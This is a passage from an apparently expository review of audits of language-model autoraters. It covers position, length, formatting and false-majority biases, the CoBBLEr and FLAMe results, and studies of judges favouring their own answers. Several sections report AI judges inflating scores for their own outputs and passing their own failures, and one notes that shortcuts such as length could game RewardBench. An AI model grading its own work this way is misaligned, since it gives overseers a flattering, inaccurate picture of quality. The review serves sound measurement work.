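The comparison isolates the effect of the added layer well, because a second autorater used the same base model, prompt, averaging and recalibration but took its probabilities from the words for the options. On 25,600 solutions written during training, the autorater with the added layer had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the other. Its Brier score was also lower (0.077 compared with 0.106), so its better calibration did not come from uninformative scores. The small model's accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent, about the same as when the reward came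 from the answer key.

Calibration was worse on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the autorater only on problems that the small model mostly failed, it gave the small model's solutions an average 28 per cent probability of being correct, but 17 per cent were correct.

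## Audits that change the prompt and watch the verdict

The experiments above check an autorater's output against labels, but an audit that edits the prompt often doesn't need labels. The auditor collects verdicts, changes one feature of the prompts that is unrelated to quality, reruns the autorater and counts the verdicts that change. The simplest version is the order swap that Li and colleagues ran on their test pairs.

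### What a fair test needs

The change must not affect the answer's quality, but not every audit checks this. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) alters answers in two ways. For cues such as a false majority, it adds the cue with a fixed template and leaves the answer unchanged. For length, sentiment and appeals to authority, it uses a language model to rewrite the answer. Because a rewrite could also make the answer better or worse, human raters compared the versions, and their ratings showed no measurable difference in quality. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) alters the spelling and punctuation of responses and assumes, without a similar check, that their meaning stays the same.

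The auditor also needs to know how many verdicts would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Suppose an autorater samples its verdicts and picks response A 80 per cent of the time, whichever response comes first. Two runs will then disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of pairs, even though order has no effect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) therefore counts only the changes beyond those expected by chance.

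For order, there is another way to remove the noise. Let a₁ be the probability that the autorater picks A when A comes first, and a₂ the probability when A comes second. Over one run in each order,

P(first-shown wins both times) − P(second-shown wins both times) = a₁(1 − a₂) − (1 − a₁)a₂ = a₁ − a₂

This difference is what A gains by moving into first place, and the sampling noise cancels. Order effects in opposite directions on different pairs also cancel, so a difference of zero doesn't prove that order has no effect.

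### Six tests in CoBBLEr

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced CoBBLEr, the audit that FLAMe's developers later used. They had 16 models answer 50 questions from two public datasets and then judge the answers in pairs. Most models judged 5,250 pairs, each in both orders. The researchers prompted the judges to choose the more coherent response, given the question and a reference answer, and labelled the responses "System Star" and "System Square".

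| Test | What the autorater sees | What counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The standard prompt, in both orders | The first-shown response wins both times, or the second-shown does |
| Model names | Real names, such as Vicuna, in place of the aliases | The same |
| Length | The standard prompt | The longer response wins |
| Own outputs | Pairs that include the autorater's own answer | Its own answer wins |
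| False majority | A claim that 85 per cent of people believe one system is better | That system wins |
| Distraction | An irrelevant remark, such as that one system likes apples and oranges | That system wins |

Koo and colleagues also ran versions of four of the tests on people. For each bias, they recruited 75 crowd workers, who each judged 15 pairs twice, the second time with the order reversed or the added sentence moved to the other response. The table compares the workers with three of the models. The workers' order and length figures are for whichever direction was stronger.

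| Test | Random choice | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Vicuna-13B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-shown wins both times | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Second-shown wins both times | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 | – |
| Longer response wins | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Own answer wins | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.27 | – |
| Follows the false majority | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
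| Follows the distraction | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the effect of order without the noise. Being shown first gives a response an advantage of 11 points when GPT-4 is the judge, 35 points with ChatGPT and 15 with Vicuna. Baize, a 7B model, picked whichever response was shown second both times on 95 per cent of pairs.

Koo and colleagues use random choice as the threshold for bias, but it is a poor standard. When each pair is judged in both orders, random choice picks the first-shown response both times in a quarter of pairs, while an autorater that ignores order and repeats its verdicts never does. The same holds for the false-majority test if the claim of majority support is attached to each response in turn, as it was in the human test. A score of 0.20 on either test is therefore below the threshold but still shows that the verdicts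 are unreliable. Low scores can also come from unusable output. LLaMA-65B scored close to zero on four of the tests, but it produced a usable verdict only 14 per cent of the time.

In a second version of the false-majority test, the prompt included a claim that 0 per cent of people preferred a system. ChatGPT stopped choosing that system altogether, so it had been responding to the number. Vicuna still chose it on 79 per cent of pairs, almost as often as before. An extra mention of a system's name seems to have been enough to sway Vicuna, which would also explain its high score on the distraction test.

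Koo and colleagues conclude that most models show these biases more strongly than people do, but they directly compare people with Vicuna, one of the weaker autoraters. GPT-4 was less affected than people by order, the false majority and the distraction. Crowd workers followed the false claim about the majority on almost half of the pairs, so labels from people who can see others' votes may carry the same bias.

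It is also debatable whether following a majority is a mistake. If an autorater's task is to predict the share of raters who prefer each response, a true statement that 85 per cent prefer one of them would contain the answer. The majority claim in CoBBLEr is false, but nothing in the prompt indicates this.

### FLAMe's average of 0.13

Vu and colleagues ran the three versions of FLAMe on CoBBLEr and compared the results with earlier ones for GPT-4 and other models. They added together the bias scores in the two directions for order and for names. For length, they reported the distance from an even split.

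| Test | Random choice | GPT-4 | FLAMe | FLAMe-RM | FLAMe-Opt-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Model names | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Length | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Own outputs | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| False majority | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Distraction | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

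The FLAMe paper reports that FLAMe matches or beats GPT-4 on all six tests. That is wrong for the false-majority test, where the false majority sways FLAMe on 18 per cent of pairs and GPT-4 on none. FLAMe is clearly better on the order test, where 8 per cent of its verdicts follow the position of the response, compared with 23 per cent of GPT-4's.

FLAMe's own-output figure of 0.38 has no clear meaning, because FLAMe wrote none of the answers in CoBBLEr. Vu and colleagues note that their models avoid self-preference because the models never judge their own responses, but they don't explain what "own" refers to in the audit. They may have assigned another model's answers to FLAMe, in which case 0.38 is the rate at which FLAMe prefers that model's answers. Even for an autorater that did write some of the answers, a lower figure isn't always better. A fair autorater that wrote answers of average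 quality would choose its own about half the time, and GPT-4's 0.78 partly reflects that GPT-4 wrote better answers than most of the other models.

The model-names test has a different fault. It counts pairs on which the verdict follows position while real names are shown, so an autorater that always chose the more famous name would pick the same response in both orders and score zero. The column does show that GPT-4's verdicts became much less consistent when names appeared, with its score rising from 0.23 to 0.79, and that FLAMe's barely changed.

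Without these two columns, FLAMe and GPT-4 both average 0.07. FLAMe does better on order and slightly better on length, GPT-4 does better on the false majority, and distractions affect neither model. All of FLAMe's lead in the overall average comes from one column that is undefined for FLAMe and another that measures order a second time.

The average has other problems too. The length score can't exceed 0.5 while the others can reach 1, so length counts for less. Random choice averages 0.30, which makes GPT-4 look no better than chance. Some tests also don't matter to some users. Someone who never shows model names to an autorater can ignore the second row, and anyone can offset the bias in the first row by running each comparison in both orders.

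The audit also does not show that training on 102 tasks reduced bias, because it leaves out PaLM-2-24B, FLAMe's starting model. FLAMe received the questions in the format it had trained on, while GPT-4's figures come from Koo and colleagues' prompt. GPT-4's verdicts were also sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so some of its inconsistency is probably sampling noise. *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)* (Hsu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also claims "minimal bias" for its trained autoraters on CoBBLEr, and an average over the same six tests would need the same scrutiny.

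### When the test set is skewed

CoBBLEr treats an evaluator as unbiased if it picks the longer response half the time. That is right only if the longer response is better half the time, which isn't the case in RewardBench, the benchmark for which Vu and colleagues tuned FLAMe-RM. They counted how often the response labelled as better is the longer one. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, gives the accuracy of always picking the longer response in Chat and the shorter one in every other category, regardless of content, assuming that no two responses have equal length.

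| RewardBench category | Longer response is the better one | Accuracy of the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Chat Hard | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| Math | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| Coding | 35.7% | 64.3% |
| Safety | 41.9% | 58.1% |

If maths and coding count equally within the reasoning category, this rule averages about 72 per cent. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 64.5 on the same benchmark and PaLM-2-24B scored 62.9 before its training. Applying the rule only requires distinguishing a chat question from a maths problem, which is easy.

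Single words can also indicate which response is better. In the safety category, "sorry" appears nearly 23 per cent more often in the better responses, because many of them are refusals. In maths, words such as "I", "need" and "find" appear mostly in the worse ones. An autorater could therefore score well on RewardBench partly by using shortcuts, and might still look unbiased in CoBBLEr, where length and quality are related differently. A perfect judge of RewardBench's maths pairs, however, would choose the longer response 6.5 per cent of the time and get a length-bias score of 0.44.

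### Are newer autoraters less biased?

The order in which answers appear affects recent models less than it affected older ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested five language models from 2026 and two older ones. It counted a bias only when the bias changed clearly more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. By that standard, answer order biased both older models but none of the 2026 models, and false claims about majority opinion did not bias the 2026 models either.

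Over all twelve tests, however, the typical 2026 model changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding either extra length or a cue of authority to the better response biased all five new models. Cues also now tend to move verdicts away from the response that contains them. In the test with the largest shift, the typical new model's verdicts moved 68 points in that direction.

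Some of those changes in verdict may reflect good judgment. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) builds its authority test by adding fabricated citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers. An autorater that marks down a good answer for containing an invented citation is penalizing a real defect, even though the auditor classed it as irrelevant.

Response order still affects the verdicts of smaller models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight autoraters on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one response is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Swapping the order changed 32 per cent of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B and 12 to 15 per cent from several MiniMax models, which were much more accurate. Harmless padding affected 55 per cent of Qwen's verdicts and about 13 per cent of MiniMax's. Across the eight autoraters, the more accurate ones tended to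 change fewer verdicts when the order was swapped (a correlation of −0.96), but this result from one dataset doesn't show that greater accuracy is the cause.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compares five autoraters from four companies on 375 controlled pairs. In most pairs, the two responses have the same content, so the right verdict is a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the response with the suspect feature minus the share for the other, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The runs date from April to June 2025, so these models are now well behind the best.

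| Autorater | Prefers the padded response | Prefers markdown to plain prose | Picks a complete answer over a cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 100% |

An autorater that favours long answers might just favour complete ones. The last column therefore gives results for 25 pairs that compare a full answer with the same answer cut to about 40 per cent of its length. All five autoraters preferred the complete answer nearly every time. On the 50 padded pairs, where the longer version adds little, only some of them still preferred it.

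Soumik interprets this as a difference between model families, with Claude preferring concise answers. With 50 pairs, the standard error of a score can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 could easily be chance. Three of the four families have only one model in the comparison, so the results can't separate a family's bias from a single model's. They do support the claim that a length correction tuned on one autorater may be wrong for another.

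The first analysis also got the direction of the effect wrong. The model that wrote the padded versions had made 16 of the 50 shorter than the originals, but the analysis scored verdicts by position instead of actual length, so every autorater seemed to prefer concise answers. The published paper still includes that claim next to the corrected figures.

The largest bias in the table is for markdown, the headings, bullet points and bold type that chatbots often produce. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-4o and 73 to 97 per cent for the other four autoraters on the same pairs. The two people agreed on only 53 per cent of pairs, so their choices are weak evidence of what readers want. The preference also varies by subject. Claude always chose markdown on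 maths questions and had no preference in creative writing, which suggests that the preference partly depends on where structure is useful.

On pairs of identical responses, no autorater favoured either position by more than 0.04, and Soumik calls position bias negligible. But identical responses are easy to call a tie. On real pairs from MT-Bench, GPT-4o declared a tie 4 per cent of the time. This rose to 21 per cent when Soumik ran each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. So order or chance changed many verdicts when the responses differed.

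### "Your own" and "another language model"

Autoraters also react to information in the prompt about who wrote a response. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ten models released in 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To produce material without a recognisable writing style, each model chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. Each model then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

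Each autorater was tested on 40 pairs of selections. Each pair matched one of its own selections with one from another model that it had scored almost equally without labels. The autorater then rated every selection under both labels, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, and the selection's true source had no detectable effect.

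Comparing these ratings with the ones given without labels shows how much each label contributes to the gap. Six of the ten models both raised scores for work labelled "own" and lowered them for work labelled "other". Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, added 0.30 and took off 0.34. Claude Opus 4.7 added 0.28 to "own" work but applied no penalty to "other" work. GPT-5.5 gave "own" work no bonus and took 0.34 off "other" work.

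Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale. As a share of the scale, this was about a third of the effect on story selections. The label did not raise every score: those for novelty and excitement rose, but those for feasibility fell.

CoBBLEr contains some earlier evidence of this effect. Under its model-names prompt, which adds "(You)" to the autorater's own answer, Koala's preference for its own answers rose from 0.48 to 0.86. GPT-4's fell from 0.78 to 0.06, probably because its verdicts had started to depend on answer position instead. Most evaluations have no reason to show such labels. The risk is greatest where a model revises its own draft and then scores the result, because the prompt usually reveals the authorship. Chae and colleagues did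 not test a remedy, and they leave open whether hiding the author removes the bias in every setting.

### Which remedies worked

Soumik compared nine ways to improve an autorater without training it, three of which are in the table. "Swap" runs the autorater on both orders of the two responses and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. "Reasoning" has the autorater write a step-by-step analysis before its verdict. "Combined" uses both and adds a scoring rubric with five criteria. The figures are the percentage of verdicts that matched the human or reference label, on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar.

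| Autorater | MT-Bench: plain | Swap | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
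| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |

Reasoning is the safest choice because it never lowered agreement on either benchmark. The combined method gave the largest gains on MT-Bench, 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash, but it lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 13 points. The rubric alone had little effect, with changes between −1 and +2 points on MT-Bench.

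Swapping the order of the responses helps on MT-Bench and hurts on LLMBar, mainly because a disagreement between the two orders counts as a tie. People called 24 per cent of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, while most of the autoraters did so on only 3 or 4 per cent, so the additional ties often match the human label. LLMBar has no ties, so every such disagreement becomes an error, even when one of the verdicts was right.

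A developer who has probabilities can avoid this loss by averaging them over both orders. Suppose the autorater gives response B a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. The two verdicts disagree, so the swap rule gives a tie, but the average is 0.65 and B wins. Agnihotri and Kapoor use this averaging in their mathematics autorater. The average is also a usable probability, though averaging alone doesn't make it calibrated.

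Methods that improved agreement did not always reduce bias. Reasoning lowered the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini Pro. But it moved GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26, and the combined method raised Llama's length score from 0.44 to 0.56. No method reduced the preference for padding in all five models. Soumik recommends stripping formatting before the responses go to the autorater, which seems sensible but was not tested.

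A more direct approach is to warn the autorater. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* tries a prompt that names the bias under test before the autorater gives its verdict. This suits an experiment in which the auditor knows which bias to name, but a developer in ordinary use would have to list every bias or guess which ones matter.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that taking a majority vote among several autoraters was not a general fix, because autoraters tend to make the same mistakes.

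### Why a stable verdict is not enough

An autorater that gave every response 7 out of 10 would pass all the single-response tests of this kind, because nothing would change its score. An audit therefore also needs changes that should affect the score. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) uses both kinds of change to test 26 autoraters that judge answers to questions about images. It measures sensitivity as the drop in score divided by the largest possible drop, and stability as 1 minus a similar fraction for harmless changes.

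GPT-5.1 scored between 0.87 and 0.96 for stability on the four kinds of harmless change, but its sensitivity was only 0.19 when Lee and colleagues replaced the image with a black square. An answer that had received 9 out of 10 would typically have lost about a point and a half, even though the autorater no longer had the image the answer described. Gemini 3 Pro had a sensitivity of 0.91 on the same test but was about as stable as GPT-5.1, so an audit of harmless changes alone would have rated the two models almost equal.

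Counting changed verdicts also misses most of what matters for calibration. If a cue lowers the probability of B from 0.95 to 0.60, the verdict stays the same and the audit records nothing. If it lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the audit records a bias. Yet in a system that accepts answers above 0.8 and sends the rest to a person, only the first change affects the outcome. The count also depends on the choice of pairs, so an auditor will find more bias in the same autorater with evenly matched responses than with lopsided ones. Measuring the average change in probability, as Li and colleagues do for order, avoids the arbitrary cutoff at 0.5, but CoBBLEr records only verdicts.

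An audit can find only the biases it tests for. None of CoBBLEr's six tests concerns formatting, yet in Soumik's comparison formatting had a larger effect than position in every model and than length in most. An autorater could have scored perfectly on CoBBLEr in 2023 and still preferred markdown nearly every time. Soumik's comparison has gaps too, because its pairs compare markdown only with plain prose and don't test code blocks, tables on their own, or the difference between formal and casual writing.

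An audit also doesn't measure how large an effect is in ordinary use. Few real prompts contain an invented opinion poll, so the false-majority result is a poor guide to the error in a leaderboard. Randomising the order of answers stops position from favouring any one model on average, though single verdicts stay unreliable. Length and formatting are harder to correct for, because they differ between models in every ordinary comparison and often go together with quality. A longer answer usually contains more information, whereas the padding in an audit is meant to add none. Developers therefore can't use the effect of padding to work out how much of a model's win rate comes from length rather than better answers.

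## Audits that separate bias from real differences in quality

In CoBBLEr, GPT-4 chose its own answers far more often than chance, but its answers were also better than most. Editing the prompt can't show how much of that preference was bias, because it can change the name on an answer but not who wrote it. An auditor needs an independent measure of answer quality to find that out.

### When a model is right to prefer itself

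On some tasks, a program can measure the quality of answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths problems, factual questions and short Python programs. Models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8, and these choices were mostly correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, it was right 97 per cent of the time.

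Yet when its own answer was the wrong one, Qwen2.5-72B still chose it 86 per cent of the time. The two figures are compatible because its answer was rarely the wrong one. If its answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs, it can choose its own answer in all 96 and in three or four of the rest.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) extends the idea to open-ended questions. It uses "gold" judgments as a proxy for true quality and subtracts them from the autorater's scores for its own answers. With scores out of ten, however, subtraction alone can't distinguish self-preference from general leniency, because an autorater that adds a point to every answer also adds one to its own.

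### A regression with a term for each explanation

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, uses regression to separate bias from real differences in quality. Its examples follow an imaginary researcher who grades answers from 1 to 10 and wants to know whether an autorater could replace her. All the data are simulated, so the examples show how to interpret the coefficients but provide no evidence about real autoraters.

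Marks are ordered, but the step from 5 to 6 may be larger than the step from 9 to 10. Ordered logistic regression allows for this by giving each marked answer a position φ on a hidden continuous scale, which nine cutpoints c₁ to c₉ divide into the ten marks:

P(mark above j) = σ(φ − cⱼ)

The position φ is a sum of terms. Dubois and colleagues introduce the terms in a series of models, each suited to a different question, instead of fitting them all at once.

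| Term | Audit question |
|---|---|
| Grader | Is the autorater harsher than people? |
| Evaluated model | Which model gives better answers? |
| Grader combined with evaluated model | Does the autorater favour a particular model, such as its own? |
| Item | Are some questions harder than others? |
| Grader combined with item | Do graders disagree more on some questions? |
| Length difference, with a slope for each grader | Does the autorater prefer longer answers? |

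Harshness is the simplest case. The regression codes the autorater as +1 and the person as −1, so a grader coefficient of −0.5 means the autorater marks one unit lower than the person on the hidden scale. If the average of their two positions for an answer falls exactly on the boundary between 7 and 8, the person gives 8 or more with probability 0.62 and the autorater with probability 0.38. The Bayesian regression produces a range of plausible values for each coefficient. Florence checks whether the range excludes zero, and whether a model with the term predicts unseen marks better than one without it.

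To test for self-preference, Florence adds a second autorater from another model family. Suppose autorater A gives model A an average of 8.0 and model B 6.5, while people give them 7.5 and 7.0. The gap is 1.5 points for the autorater and 0.5 for people, so autorater A favours its own model by one point more than people do. Comparing the gaps cancels out general harshness, which lowers both of the autorater's scores, and any quality difference that people also see. Dubois and colleagues instead emphasise the gap between autorater A's two combined terms. This is less safe because their model doesn't constrain these terms, so part of model A's real advantage can end up in them.

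Length appears in a separate model for pairwise verdicts:

logit P(first model's answer wins) = β₀ + pair of models + grader + slope for that grader × length difference

With a slope of 0.5 per hundred tokens, a hundred extra tokens raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 0.50 to 0.62. Dubois and colleagues interpret a positive slope as a preference for length regardless of quality. But a model's longer answers may be its better ones, and the pair term doesn't account for this because it captures only the average difference between two models. An audit therefore needs to compare the autorater's slope with the human slope, which the same regression estimates.

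### Noise or a consistent difference

Suppose a person marks three answers 7, 8 and 9 and the autorater marks them 5, 6 and 7. They never agree, but adding two points to each of the autorater's marks would make them all match. If the autorater had given 7, 5 and 6, adding the same number to each mark would not make them all match. Ordinary agreement statistics don't distinguish the two cases.

Dubois and colleagues simulate new marks from the fitted regression, with and without the graders' average harshness. In their example, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, starts below zero and rises substantially once they remove harshness. Most of the disagreement was therefore a consistent shift, which recalibration can undo, unlike noise.

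### The same approach with real marks

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, applied a similar regression to real data. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then marked one another's answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and factual correctness. Three trained people also marked every answer. For each autorater, the regression is

autorater's mark = general level + β × human mark + γ if the answer is its own + λ if a relative wrote it

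plus an adjustment for the quality being marked. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked their own answers higher than the human marks justified, while Llama 3 8B marked its own lower, mainly on faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude models also favoured relatives, which Llama and Mistral models didn't. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0. That is small, but about as large as the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

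This method depends on the human marks being precise. For example, an unbiased autorater might measure quality perfectly and have answers that really are better by 0.10. If only 60 per cent of the variance in human marks reflects quality and the rest is noise, the regression attributes 0.06 to quality and the remaining 0.04 to self-preference. Noise is a concern here because Krippendorff's alpha among the human raters averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same mark 81 per cent of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and repeated the analysis with marks from unrelated models in place of the human ones. They found a similar pattern, so noise in the human marks is less likely to explain all of the measured self-preference.

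### Another model's wrong answer as a control

The 86 per cent that Chen and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-72B also has an innocent explanation. When a model gets a question wrong, it may be unable to recognise the right answer either, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control. They took questions that the autorater had answered wrongly and a reference model correctly, and recorded the probability that the autorater chose its own answer. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, kept the reference answer, and recorded the probability again. Self-preference is the difference:

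P(chooses own wrong answer) − P(chooses the other model's wrong answer)

On open questions, an answer is "wrong" if independent models preferred the reference answer. When several models failed on the same question, the second probability is an average over those models.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way. One was *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), which reported that self-preference rises with a model's ability to recognise its own writing. The table shows some of their results, in percentage points.

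| Task | Autorater | Chooses own wrong answer | Minus the control | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Maths | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 | −3.8 | 50 |
| Factual questions | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 19.3 | 50 |
| Factual questions | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Factual questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7 | −12.6 | 210 |
| Open instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 | 4.9 | 2,261 |
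| Open instructions | Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3 | 11.9 | 873 |
| News summaries | GPT-4 | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

(The 54.1 for Qwen2.5-72B is lower than 86 because it averages probabilities, while Chen and colleagues counted verdicts.)

The autorater's uncertainty on hard questions explains an average of 89.6 per cent of measured self-preference, and half of the results lose statistical significance after controlling for it. The 89.6 per cent figure matches a simple average over 50 combinations of model and task, excluding news summaries. That average includes reductions of more than 100 per cent, which occur wherever the control exceeds the original figure. Capping these at 100 lowers the average to about 85 per cent, so uncertainty still explains most of the measured self-preference.

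Some of the samples are tiny, so a loss of significance is limited evidence that the bias has gone. On maths, Qwen2.5-7B had only 29 wrong answers, and its remaining preference of 9.4 points just missed the significance threshold (p = 0.051). The average also hides the fact that the larger Qwen models often keep a clear preference for their own answers. These models are closer to the ones developers would choose as autoraters.

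### How well matched are the wrong answers?

The control assumes that the two wrong answers are equally bad, but Roytburg and colleagues only require that both lost to the same reference. If the other model's mistake is more obvious, the autorater will reject it more often and the difference will overstate self-preference. A subtler mistake has the opposite effect.

They checked this in two ways. One kept only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the autorater's, and the other kept only the two models closest to the autorater in overall accuracy. The table gives the remaining self-preference in points, averaged over maths, factual questions and code.

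| Autorater | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |

These three models prefer their own answers under every version, but the size of the preference varies by as much as sixfold. The other eight show no consistent preference for their own answers, and for four of them the preference changes sign between versions. The control is therefore better evidence that some large models favour themselves than it is for any particular estimate of how much.

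The audit is weakest on open tasks, where other models also decide which answer is better. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4 may have preferred the substitutes because they were better, even though they also lost to the reference, so the −22.8 isn't good evidence that GPT-4 underrates its own summaries. Substitutes from the autorater's own model family could also hide a preference for that family, but leaving them out changed little.

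### Self-preference with yes-or-no criteria

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports larger effects in a different setting. Each autorater is given one response and one criterion, such as "no commas", and judges whether the response meets it. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both wrote the responses and graded them.

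A program can check the criteria in two of the three benchmarks. IFEval tests simple instructions, and in LiveCodeBench each criterion is one test that the code should pass. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has medical conversations with criteria written by people, and the majority verdict of five models serves as the truth.

The study measures how often the autorater wrongly marks a criterion as met when the response fails it. The self-preference ratio is this rate for the autorater's own responses divided by the average rate for responses from models in other families.

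| Autorater | LiveCodeBench: own | Others | Ratio | HealthBench: own | Others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 38.0% | 34.5% | 1.10 |
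| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 |

The ratio is clearly above 1 for eight of the twelve autoraters on LiveCodeBench, but for only two on IFEval. On HealthBench it is clearly above 1 for six and clearly below 1 for four. Self-preference is therefore common but far from universal. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so high partly because it makes very few mistakes when judging other models' code. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio is only 1.34, yet it passes more than three quarters of its own failures.

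Self-preference can change final scores enough to matter. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than the five-model reference did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points higher.

Part of GPT-5's ratio on code comes from mistakes that are hard for any evaluator to spot. A committee of five autoraters from different families, including GPT-5, still had a ratio of 4.2 for GPT-5's code. gpt-oss-120B, also from OpenAI, passed about 30 per cent of GPT-5's failures but only 20 per cent of its own. This could be bias toward a related model, but a stronger model's errors may also be subtler.

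Pombal and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-5 with single rivals on criteria that both had failed. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 5.5 on LiveCodeBench (95 per cent interval 3.1 to 12.8) and 1.46 on HealthBench (1.32 to 1.62). This comparison is their closest equivalent to Roytburg and colleagues' control, and GPT-5's preference remains. But two programs can fail the same test for very different reasons, so the match on difficulty is still imperfect.

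### Why both results can hold

The main figures of the two studies measure different things. A hypothetical autorater can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. It catches every wrong answer to those 80 questions and accepts half of the wrong answers to the other 20, whoever wrote them. Its own 20 mistakes are all on the questions it can't answer, so it accepts 10 of them and gives itself a score of 90. A rival also makes 20 mistakes, but only five are on those questions. The autorater accepts 2.5 of them on average and gives the rival 82.5.

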